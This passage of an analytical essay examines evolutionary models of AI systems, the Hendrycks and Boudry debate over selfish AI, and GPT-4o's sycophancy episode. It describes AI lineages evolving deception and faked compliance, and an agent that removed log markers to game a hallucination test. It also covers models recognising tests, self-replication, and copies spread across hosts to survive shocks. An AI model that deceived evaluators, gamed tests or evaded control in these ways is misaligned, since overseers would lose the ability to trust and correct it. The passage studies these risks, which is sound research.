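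rise in mean fitness = variance of fitness / mean fitness

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it cannot be negative. Mean fitness therefore cannot fall, and it stops rising only when all remaining types are equally fit.

In the population used earlier, 50 replicators leave three copies each and 50 leave one. Mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so the theorem gives a rise of 0.5. In the next generation, three quarters of the replicators leave three copies and one quarter leave one, so mean fitness is 2.5.

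Now suppose the fitter programs design their own successors, and half of those successors have a fitness of only 1. The 200 new programs include 75 with a fitness of 3 and 125 with a fitness of 1, for a mean of 1.75. Selection still raises the mean by 0.5, but transmission lowers it by 0.75. In biology, mutations are usually rare enough or small enough to keep the transmission term modest. One round of redesign can change a program completely, so the term may be large, and either positive or negative.

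In the extreme case, each program designs exactly one successor, so the tree is a single line. With only one program in each generation, selection cannot occur, and fitness can follow any sequence, including one that falls to zero. Harris acknowledges that it seems odd for a capable AI to design a worse successor, but notes that a temporary loss of fitness may lead to a later gain.

Harris therefore measures long-term success by the "lineage exponent", the geometric mean of the growth factor per generation of a program's whole lineage over an unlimited future. Suppose lineage A has a fitness of 3 for two generations and 1 from then on, while lineage B has a fitness of 1 for one generation and 2 after that. A leads by nine to two after two generations, but B overtakes it in the fifth and is about 57 times as large after the tenth. The exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B.

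A program's lineage exponent can never exceed that of its ancestors, because their lineages include its own. Harris proves that a lineage's share of the population shrinks toward zero if its exponent is below that of the population as a whole. The Huxley-Gödel system applies a similar idea when it uses descendants' scores, but it can use only a limited number of descendants, whereas the exponent depends on all future generations.

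### When fitness must rise

Harris gives two conditions that rule out a collapse in fitness. Both use a fixed probability, η (eta), that applies to every program in the tree.

| Condition | Requirement for every program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Fitness may rise, fluctuate or fall to zero |
| η-preservation | A chance of at least η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself | Long-run average growth is at least η times the highest reachable fitness |
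| η-locking, if fitness has an upper limit | A chance of at least η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself | Mean fitness converges on the highest reachable value |
| η-locking, if fitness has no upper limit | The same | Mean fitness reaches ever higher values, but many programs may still have low fitness |

η-preservation can give only a weak guarantee. If the highest reachable fitness is 10 and η is 0.1, the average growth factor is at least 1 per generation, which only ensures that the population does not shrink in the long run.

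Locking works because it restores exact heredity. Once a program with a fitness of 10 has appeared, its locked copies keep that fitness however badly its other successors turn out. The ratio of these copies to locked copies with a fitness of 9 grows by a factor of 1.11 per generation, or about 190 over 50 generations. Harris also proves that, when fitness has an upper limit, locked copies come to make up almost the whole population, so the condition that guarantees the highest fitness also nearly ends self-design.

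The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine also protects good designs from bad successors, by keeping archived agents available as parents. These agents do not multiply by themselves, so the locking theorem does not apply to them directly.

### Selection for deception

If people allocate computing power according to how useful an AI system seems, a system can get more of it by being useful or by misleading people about how useful it is. Harris models fitness as the sum of two contributions, one from real capability and one from deception. He assumes that the two vary independently and that a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Given these assumptions, η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, both contributions rise to their highest reachable values.

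Suppose capability can contribute up to 8 points to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. A fully capable, fully deceptive program has a fitness of 10, while an equally capable honest one has 8. Starting from equal numbers, the deceptive type outnumbers the honest type by about 87 to one after 20 generations. A less capable program, with 7 points from capability and 2 from deception, also outcompetes the honest one because its fitness is 9.

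Any trait that attracts computing power without adding usefulness would spread in the same way as deception, because the proof uses nothing specific to deception. The result also depends on deception and capability contributing independently to fitness. If resources spent on deceiving evaluators reduced capability, selection would favour the highest sum of the two contributions, which might include little deception or a great deal.

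Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, though he accepts that programs could still evolve "reward hacking", which raises a score without doing what the test was meant to measure. Even if fitter programs are more useful on average, that may not be enough protection if a single badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe.

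The tree leaves out several things that real systems do. Programs in the model do not communicate, adjust their designs to what rivals are doing, or combine code from different branches. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, a system that already combines code across branches.

### Growth in a changing environment

Another theory concerns the speed of adaptation. In their November 2026 draft, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao compare natural selection with learning and with deliberate search, measuring success by long-run growth.

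In their model, every member of a lineage chooses between two actions, and takes the first with probability f. The environment then rewards the first action with probability p and the second otherwise. It makes the same choice for everyone. Members who took the rewarded action leave m copies, and the rest leave none. The expected logarithm of a lineage's growth factor is

log growth = ln m + p × ln f + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

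This is highest when f equals p. If the first action succeeds 80% of the time, the best lineage has 80% of its members take it. A lineage in which every member took it would leave more copies on average in any one generation, but it would die out the first time the second action succeeded, so its chance of lasting ten generations is about 11%.

Lo and Zhao call the growth lost through a worse choice of f "growth regret", and prove that it equals the relative entropy between p and f, a measure from information theory of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

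loss = p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

For a lineage with f = 0.5 when the best value is 0.8, the loss is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

per generation. Let each successful member leave two copies. The lineage at 0.5 then stays the same size, since half its members double and the other half leave nothing. The lineage at 0.8 grows by a factor of 1.6 in good generations and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in bad ones. Over ten generations with the typical eight good and two bad, it grows 6.9-fold, which is e^(10 × 0.193).

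### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the best behaviour changes permanently. A small adapted lineage already has the new best behaviour, and everyone else has the old one. The three mechanisms differ in what can happen to the second group:

- In Darwinian evolution, its behaviour never changes, and the population adapts only as the adapted lineage outgrows it.
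- In Lamarckian evolution, it also learns, closing a fraction λ of the remaining distance to the best behaviour in each generation, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
- In agent-directed evolution, it first generates n variants. Each closes a random part of the distance, up to a maximum fraction ρ. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

The "adaptation rate" is the speed at which the population's loss shrinks in the long run:

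| Mechanism | Adaptation rate |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ |
| Lamarckian | −2 ln(1 − λ) |
| Agent-directed | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G |

Δ is the loss from the old behaviour in the new environment, and G is the average gain from the best of the n variants. The factor of 2 appears because the loss near the optimum is proportional to the square of the distance from it. Agent-directed evolution always has a higher rate than Lamarckian evolution because G is positive. Lamarckian evolution has a higher rate than Darwinian evolution only if learning is fast enough that λ > 1 − e^(−Δ).

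When the best behaviour changes from 0.4 to 0.6, Δ is 0.081 and learning must close at least 7.8% of the distance per generation. Lo and Zhao simulated this case with λ = 10%, ρ = 50% and an adapted lineage that began as one member in 10,000. The loss fell to 1% of its starting value in an average of 145 generations under Darwinian evolution, 22 under Lamarckian evolution, 6.2 under agent-directed evolution with one variant, and 3.9 with ten variants.

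Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the adapted lineage starts out rare and needs about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. With λ at only 1%, learning alone took 223 generations, longer than natural selection. Adding one variant would still give the highest long-run rate, about 0.63 compared with 0.16 for the Darwinian mechanism.

This ranking depends largely on the assumptions. The Darwinian population has no mutation, so it can never adapt unless some member starts with the right behaviour. Learning and search always move towards the best behaviour, and the evaluator always recognises the best variant, so adding these processes is bound to increase speed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, about half of all directed changes left an agent unable to edit code, and the version that relied on such changes without an archive barely improved. The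 theory is more informative about how much an agent should search. If generating variants uses up resources, the best number depends on how large a change each can make, and an agent should generate fewer when the problem is hard.

### Selection under a wrong evaluation target

Lo and Zhao next let the evaluator's target differ from the best behaviour. Search and learning then approach the wrong target exactly as fast as they would have approached the right one. With more variants, the lineage gets there sooner. Its measured performance keeps improving, but its true loss settles at a fixed amount above zero.

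Natural selection in the model still depends on real reproductive success, so an adapted lineage can eventually take over. In the table, the best behaviour is 0.8 and a lineage starts at 0.5, with a loss of 0.193. The last column shows how long an adapted lineage takes to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population after the other lineage reaches its target.

| Evaluator's target | True loss at the target | Generations until the adapted lineage makes up half |
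|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.026 | 360 |
| 0.6 | 0.092 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.534 | 17 |

A target of 0.3 nearly triples the loss, even though the evaluator records steady progress. A target of 0.7 removes 87% of the loss, so faster search helps at first. But the remaining error is so small that selection takes hundreds of generations to correct it.

This correction requires that some lineage already has the right behaviour and that something other than the evaluator decides who reproduces. The Darwin Gödel Machine's design meets neither requirement, because the benchmark both guides the changes and largely determines which agents become parents. Lo and Zhao describe a case in which Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce hallucinated tool use, where an agent falsely claims to have used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers in its logs that the test used to detect such claims.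 This resembles Ofria's experiment in Avida, where programs escaped deletion by copying slowly only when they were being tested. Because the evaluation was automatic, the case also shows the limits of Harris's proposal to replace human judgement with objective tests.

Hiding the test from the agents could make such changes harder. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a system called AIDE² that keeps a rewrite of its own code only after a hidden evaluation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposed changes could see the private tests, although Zhang and colleagues inspected the resulting code and found no answers copied from them. A hidden test can still measure the wrong thing. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer together with the coding agents, so part of the evaluation changes between generations and may drift.

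### Theorems and tests

Harris's results and Lo and Zhao's are theorems about mathematical models. No one has checked either theory against data from AI systems, and Lo and Zhao's simulations use the same assumptions as their proofs. The experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine tested whether an archive and self-modification improve results, but only for agents that write software and over 80 rounds.

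An archive could provide some of the missing data. If 20 of 80 new agents scored at least as well as their parents, the average chance of preserving fitness would be about 25%. This average would not establish η-preservation, which requires a minimum chance for every program that could arise, including those not yet designed. A lineage could preserve its fitness for 80 rounds and then reach a design whose successors all fail.

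The result on wrong targets is easier to test. Lo and Zhao cite related evidence from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found in 2023 that optimising harder against a learned reward model can widen the gap between measured reward and true quality. To test self-designing agents, researchers could put a known flaw in the benchmark, keep a sound version hidden, and vary how many successors each parent produces. If the theorem carries over, more successors per parent should make scores on the flawed benchmark rise faster, while scores on the hidden version level off at about the same value in every group.

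## AI models that developers and customers select

Most people who use AI use models that a company trained, chose for release and runs on its own computers, rather than agents that rewrite themselves. The company runs as many copies as customers will pay for. Customers compare rival products, and engineers at every company study the ones that sell. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection acts on AI systems through this competition and will favour selfish ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said something similar in interviews recorded between 2016 and 2019, which Boudry and Friederich quote. He thought natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first unless people programmed advanced AI correctly.

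### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from Lewontin's three conditions and adds two claims about what selection will do:

1. Variation: there will be many AI agents, and they will differ because companies, armies and private users want different things from them.
2. Retention: each generation of AI resembles the one before, because developers copy earlier systems, modify them or learn from them.
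3. Differential fitness: people adopt, copy and imitate some AIs more than others.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the processes that sometimes produce altruism will not make AIs altruistic towards people.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because selfish agents will outcompete any unselfish ones that developers build.

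In one of his examples, a company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will generally do better. If the two agents start with equal numbers of copies, and the second's numbers grow with its business by an extra 5% each quarter, it will have about 2.7 times as many copies as the first after five years. This assumes that the second agent is never caught, or that being caught costs less than it earns.

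The first and third steps are easy to accept. The second, retention, is weaker than it looks, because Hendrycks considers it met if earlier systems influence later ones in any way, even when a developer trains a new model from scratch and reuses only the network design or the data. But selection can spread a trait only if successors inherit that particular trait, and retraining may remove it.

For the fourth step, he points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, and language models picked up abilities their developers had neither planned nor expected. At each stage, developers gave up some understanding and control for better performance. This is good evidence that competition rewards performance over transparency, but none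 of these programs did anything to spread itself.

The fifth step depends on how altruism evolves. Animals may help those who can return the favour, but AIs far more capable than people would gain little from an exchange with them. Animals also help their relatives, and AIs would be more closely related to one another than to us. (Hendrycks states the condition for this backwards, since relatedness has to exceed the ratio of cost to benefit.) Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete other groups, but groups of AIs alone might do better than groups that include people. Hendrycks also doubts that AIs would become kind by reasoning about morality. They would have to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the AIs would have to act on them.

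### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. A liver fluke is selfish in this sense when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant. An AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, also applies the word to AIs that help people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control.

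The definition is so broad that the conclusion could be true without being alarming. A translation program may spread widely and put translators out of work while following every instruction and switching off when told to. The catastrophes that Hendrycks fears require AIs that deceive people, seek power or resist being switched off, and selection favours those traits only where they lead to more copies.

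Hendrycks describes how an AI that people depend on, or that is awkward to remove, is less likely to be switched off. An AI may also spread because it appears useful when it isn't. People train models by rewarding answers they believe are right, so a model can earn rewards by telling them what they already think or want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, and Hendrycks expected existing training methods to encourage it.

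### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. They place AI far from the paradigm cases on Godfrey-Smith's scale because engineers foresee the effects of changes and borrow designs from one another. They think domestication, in which people choose the parents, is a better comparison.

An essay on the website Human Progress gives the usual test of domestication, which is whether people control an animal's reproduction. Animals that escape and regain that control are feral. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard. Dog breeders select strongly against aggression towards people but have bred some dogs to fight other animals, so the result depends on what the breeder wants.

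Competition between breeders does not make their dogs vicious if buyers want gentle ones. Similarly, AI companies can compete ruthlessly to sell obedient, harmless products. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies, and argue that fierce market competition need not have the same results as blind selection.

This reply works for traits that developers and customers can see. But a developer who selects for obedience may still copy an AI model that obeys only during tests, much as deception spreads in Harris's model of self-designing programs.

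Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced on their own and competed without human supervision, because they would resist being reprogrammed or switched off. They disagree with him about whether a competitive market already amounts to selection of that kind.

### Breeder and ecosystem settings

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argue that AI may be moving towards uncontrolled evolution. They distinguish between breeder and ecosystem settings. Developers who test many variants of a prompt or model and keep the best are breeders. Tierra, with its parasites and hyper-parasites, is a small ecosystem.

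The authors think some methods are bringing AI systems closer to evolving in the wild, though they do not claim that AI systems already do so. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, his first reply to them, Boudry objects that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which of its agents have offspring. He is right about that system, since its agents cannot reproduce outside the experiment.

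Evolution in an open environment could be fast, because AI systems can inherit directed changes. Steels calls its potential speed "deeply alarming" in a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* also includes the authors' argument that a language model could work out which abilities it needed to survive and find code that provides them, much as bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by taking up genes from unrelated bacteria.

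The researchers therefore want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, and they would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They would also treat fine-tuned models, merged models and adapters (small files that modify a model's behaviour) as genetic material. They want complete control because partial control favours systems that can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

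Central control is hard when anyone can download a model's weights. Müller and colleagues point out that many users, hobbyists and competitors then decide which variants spread. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for holding users' attention, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, since thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a central plan. He adds that varied tastes make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish in the same way. If criminals breed harmful AI, he blames their intentions, as one would blame tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes.

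That answer distinguishes harmful breeding from blind selection, but it also makes domestication less reassuring. "Domesticated" then means only that someone chose the trait, and that person may have wanted something dangerous.

### Does breeding for intelligence weaken the breeder?

Breeders usually select animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which do not affect how easily people can control them, but developers select AI for intelligence. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues warn that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control".

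Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example shows that a program can be skilled without such a desire. But playing chess requires no information about the people testing the program, while the general ability that developers want from a language model may include recognising a test.

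When breeders select for one trait, they can also change others that tend to accompany it. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models can recognise when someone is testing them, and a developer keeps the ten most capable. If six of those ten can recognise tests, the share with that ability rises from 20% to 60%. If recognising tests were unrelated to capability, the share would stay at about 20%. The objection therefore depends on evidence about which abilities go together. It does not depend on models having a desire to dominate. Ofria's programs had no such desire, yet they passed his speed test by not copying themselves during it.

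### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a PNAS commentary arguing that the three researchers had overstated how close a dangerous Darwinian regime was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding under human control can go wrong. People will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model fails once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the fault, but a service that handles 100 million tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times daily.

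Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this is a risk but notes that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years without knowing about genetics. The comparison leaves out that a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy, whereas a dog's hidden bad temper is limited to that dog.

The reply's second argument is that a deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to obtain the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing and continue a story about a scheming machine as they would continue a love story. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and he believes the opposite is happening, because laboratories retrain models that they catch deceiving people. This retraining selects only against deception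 that the laboratories can detect.

Müller and colleagues also cite the Fudan and Palisade experiments as evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but say it could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. The experiments provide evidence about whether agents could copy themselves, but they don't show whether some variants would be more successful than others because of traits that their copies inherit.

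Boudry expects that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases it. He predicts an arms race that nobody wins permanently, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and decades of computer viruses have not caused a true catastrophe. The viruses are weak evidence because programmers made nearly all their variants. A reader of his first essay offered a better reason for hope. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely than wolves to be friendly because they descend from animals that people bred, so a feral AI might also keep some of its docility.

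The two sides differ less over policy, and Boudry supports the researchers' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He objects, however, to their use of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible damage. He argues that the principle has held back nuclear energy, genetically modified crops and a Covid vaccine, and that many people died as a result.

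### What training selects

Boudry also quotes an essay by Drexler, the engineer who had argued that designed machines are too brittle to evolve. Drexler writes that AI development selects parameters, network designs and training procedures, and that whole systems do not face pressure to survive. A single AI product may combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, leaving no lasting entity that could have an interest in surviving.

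Training usually adjusts one set of parameters repeatedly so that the model's answers score better. Each new set replaces the last, so no copies accumulate. Copying occurs when developers choose between candidate models or reuse a successful training method, which may then have more descendants than any model it produced.

This is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary training gives models an instinct for survival, but other unwanted traits can still spread. If one training method makes models flatter people, and those models sell, other companies may adopt the method without copying the models' parameters. Boudry goes further than Drexler when he says that a deployed model's future propagation does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. But companies do train on users' ratings, and they run more copies of models that users like.

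### When people restore the AIs that help them

Samuel Butler also suggested that machines might treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when natural selection would make that true. In their model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power running an AI model. An "aligned" instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, while a "self-directed" instance spends everything on making more copies. A lineage's heritable trait is the share of its instances that are aligned.

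Alignment is a disadvantage in normal times. But with probability p in each generation, a shock such as a failure of shared infrastructure or a coordinated shutdown hits all instances at once. People then restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If people offer no other reward, the aligned share that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

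f = p / c − (1 − p) × (1 − s) / r − (1 − p) × h / r

where r = 2s − 1, and h is the AIs' capacity to restore themselves divided by people's capacity to restore them. A negative result means zero, and a result above 1 means 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third subtracts what the AIs can do for themselves.

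With a shock in 2% of generations and a cost of 10%, the formula gives these shares:

| Chance that people restore an aligned instance (s) | AIs' own capacity relative to people's (h) | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 25% | 0 |

The first row shows how a minority of aligned instances can insure a lineage against a shock. Over 50 generations with one shock, a lineage with 20% aligned instances ends up about 13 times as large as a fully aligned one, because full alignment slows growth in each of the 49 normal generations. A fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the shock wipes it out.

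AIs' dependence on people is not enough for selection to favour aligned ones. If people restore all instances equally often, helping people puts only the aligned instances at a disadvantage, while every lineage benefits from a richer or larger human population. People also cannot be relied on to keep choosing carefully, because judging AIs takes effort and those who leave it to others get the same benefits.

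Lo and Zhao also consider punishment. People now limit the copying of instances that they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge 10% of instances. Besides complying at a cost of 10%, an AI lineage can fake compliance at a cost of 15%. (It can also escape control altogether, but in this example that costs 20% and never pays.)

| Reduction in copies for instances judged self-directed | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking compliance | Favoured type |
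|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | Faking compliance |

The middle columns give the number of copies relative to an unpunished self-directed instance. Harsh penalties favour faking because compliant instances are sometimes penalised by mistake, while successful fakes never are. Genuine compliance produces the most copies only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. More accurate judgement widens this range, and if people misjudged only 5% of instances, compliance would produce more copies than faking even at the maximum penalty. This adds a condition to the domestication argument, since breeders who punish more severely than their tests justify may breed for deception.

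The authors call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate the quantities involved. Selection in the model can be very slow. In three simulated cases, the median time for the population to come close to the favoured share ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year. The model leaves out AI companies, whose decisions would matter far more over the next few decades.

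### GPT-4o, withdrawn and restored

Users' approval affected both how OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved and how long it lasted. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter its users and endorse plainly bad ideas. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. It then explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, the small number of users who tried the update had seemed to like it, while some expert testers had found the model's manner slightly off.

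Many of the users who campaigned for GPT-4o's return that August, after OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5, missed its warmth or had grown attached to it. Their protests favoured a familiar companion, a different trait from the momentarily pleasing replies that users' ratings had favoured in the spring. The version that OpenAI brought back was also different from the one it had withdrawn in April.

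OpenAI made every decision about copying. It chose the training signal, released the update, withdrew it, retired the model and brought it back. Users influenced those decisions through ratings, complaints and subscriptions. This fits Boudry and Friederich's account of domestication, although OpenAI, as the breeder, at first got a trait it did not want because it relied on a poor measure.

The episode also supports part of what Hendrycks predicted. Rewarding the model for users' approval led it to flatter them, and it proved hard to retire once people depended on it. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o sought its own return. Customers can bring back a product that has no goals, as they did with Coca-Cola's old recipe in 1985. In Lo and Zhao's terms, GPT-4o went through a shutdown and people restored it. Such restorations favour helpful models only if users can distinguish help from flattery, and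 judging by the ratings in April, they often cannot.

There is little evidence that later models inherited anything from the flattering version. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, so the April update left no obvious successors. The update could have influenced later models indirectly, through stored conversations and ratings or through engineers' ideas about what users like, but OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show whether it did. The company also learned to test for flattery and trained GPT-5 to flatter less, so the update may have led to later models that are less flattering. After complaints, however, OpenAI made GPT-5's manner warmer.

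Later models may flatter users without having inherited the trait, because training on human approval may produce it afresh. A developer could test for inheritance by training two successors in the same way, one from a flattering parent and one from a version without the trait. If the first flattered users in 30% of test conversations and the second in 12%, the difference would be evidence of inheritance. If both flattered users in 30%, the training method would be the more likely cause.

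### What each side would have to show

Hendrycks's argument depends on an unwanted trait spreading over several generations of models because successors inherit it, even though developers try to remove it. The error threshold is the same as for the defective assemblers, so a trait that brings 20% more copies spreads only if more than 83% of successors inherit it. The trait declines if developers remove it from a quarter of successors, but if they notice only half of those cases and remove it from an eighth, 87.5% keep it and it spreads. Evidence that AI companies compete, or that models sometimes deceive, does not establish how many more copies a trait brings or what share of successors inherit it.

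Boudry and Friederich would have to show that developers can detect harmful traits, that they remove these traits even when customers like them, and that few copies of the models escape the developers' control. Boudry cites a report that newer models score better on alignment tests. Those scores would be stronger evidence if they came from tests that developers had not used to choose or train the models.

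Müller and colleagues say two kinds of evidence are missing: a measured link between greater capability and weaker control in models that developers trained in otherwise similar ways, and an AI lineage outside the laboratory whose inherited differences affect how well it spreads.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how to look for such a lineage. They would check every AI deployment for five things:

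- whether it can start new instances of itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or other changes persist and pass to later instances;
- whether it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting its own code;
- whether rewards, market success or the need to avoid removal favour some variants over others;
- whether it has access to outside resources such as cloud computers.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, adapters, merged models and reward models. Such records for GPT-4o and its successors would let an investigator check whether the ratings behind the April update went into any later model.

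## Whether fitness can be defined for artificial replicators

An investigator with complete records of ancestry could work out which AI systems had left the most descendants, but only after deciding what counts as a descendant. The records would not explain why those systems did well. Philosophers of biology have disagreed since the 1970s about how to define fitness for organisms. Most of the difficulties are worse for machines and software, though one is easier.

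### Is "survival of the fittest" circular?

The philosopher Karl Popper complained in 1974 that if "the fittest" just means those that leave the most offspring, no observation could count against evolutionary theory. In 1959 Michael Scriven had used identical twins to show why actual reproductive success is a poor definition of fitness. In the usual version of the example, lightning kills one twin and the other goes on to have children. Under that definition, the survivor was fitter, although the twins did not differ in any relevant way.

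Robert Brandon (1978) and Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) gave the standard answer, defining fitness as a propensity: an individual's tendency to survive and reproduce, whether or not it gets the chance to show it. *Taming fitness* (Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat, 2020) compares this to the fragility of a vase. A fragile vase may survive a fall and a sturdy one may break, but fragility still explains why most vases of one kind break and most of another do not. Similarly, an individual's number of offspring is evidence of its fitness but can be misleading.

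This answer helps only if investigators can learn about a propensity independently of the outcome it is meant to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes that "these variants reproduced at different rates" leaves open whether the variation caused the difference and whether a repeat would turn out similarly. Investigators can settle both questions by repeating the trial or by studying how the variants work, but with organisms they can seldom do much of either. According to Doulcier and colleagues, biologists cannot yet work out reproductive output from an organism's physical properties, except perhaps in the simplest ecological and laboratory settings.

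Software is easier to study in this respect. Avida's researchers could calculate a program's expected rate of copying from its code and its rewards before it had copied itself. They could also reverse one mutation and see what changed. In the random soups, repeated runs showed how often a hand-written replicator took over, whereas one failed run might have made it look unfit.

Agents on the open internet are a harder case, because nobody can rerun the internet from the same starting point. Tests in a closed network measure an agent's propensity in that network, which may be a poor guide to its propensity elsewhere.

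### When the average misleads

A propensity covers a range of possible outcomes, and a single number can leave out most of them. Doulcier and colleagues give the example of a fair die and a loaded die that lands only on one or six, half the time each. Both dice have an average score of 3.5.

Variation in the number of copies a type leaves can decide which type wins. Suppose a steady type always leaves two copies per member. A volatile type leaves an average of half a copy per member in bad generations and four in good ones. In a bad generation, half its members leave one copy and the rest leave none. Good and bad generations are equally likely, and each affects every member of the volatile type at once.

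The volatile type has the higher mean, (0.5 + 4) / 2 = 2.25, but growth compounds across generations. One good generation and one bad one multiply its population by 4 × 0.5 = 2, or about 1.41 (√2) per generation. The steady type grows fourfold over the same two generations.

| Generations | Growth of the steady type | Mean growth of the volatile type | Growth of the volatile type in a typical run | Chance that the volatile type is ahead |
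|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 3,325-fold | 32-fold | 17% |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 11 million | 1,024-fold | 6% |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 4.1 × 10^17 | 34 million | 0.8% |

The mean stays high because a few very lucky runs produce enormous populations. In most runs, the volatile type falls further and further behind. The geometric mean is 1.41. Averaging the logarithms of the growth factors is equivalent to taking this mean, which is why Lo and Zhao's measure of growth uses logarithms.

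This result depends on all members of the volatile type having good or bad luck together. If each member's luck were independent, a large volatile type would multiply by close to 2.25 in every generation and would soon outnumber the steady one. Doulcier and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of chance. Independent accidents matter less as a population grows, because they average out, but an event that affects every member matters as much in a population of a million as in one of ten.

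The same event often affects many copies of a program at once. Copies on one computer all stop when it fails, and agents that call the same hosted model all change when the company updates it. Exact copies also share the risk of detection, since a scanner that detects one will detect all the others.

A type can reduce such risks by spreading out. Suppose the volatile type divides its copies equally among several hosts, each host has good and bad generations independently of the others, and the copies redistribute themselves evenly after each generation.

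| Number of hosts | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.04 |
| Very many | 2.25 |

With four hosts, the volatile type grows slightly faster than the steady one. An agent with instructions to spread its copies across four hosting companies could therefore have an inherited advantage over one that used a single company, even though both made the same number of copies on average.

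*What Is, and What Good Is, Fitness?* (Sarkar, 2024) recounts that Takacs and Bourrat objected to the geometric mean in 2022 because it works badly where generations overlap. They preferred the growth rate at each moment. Two other philosophers, Autzen and Okasha, agreed that fitness should not be defined as the geometric mean.

The objection matters for software because programs take different amounts of time to reproduce. Suppose one program doubles its numbers every day and another quadruples its numbers every three days. The second looks twice as fit per generation, but growth per day correctly ranks the first higher, since after six days there are 64 copies of the first for every one at the start and only 16 of the second.

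### Files, instances or computing time

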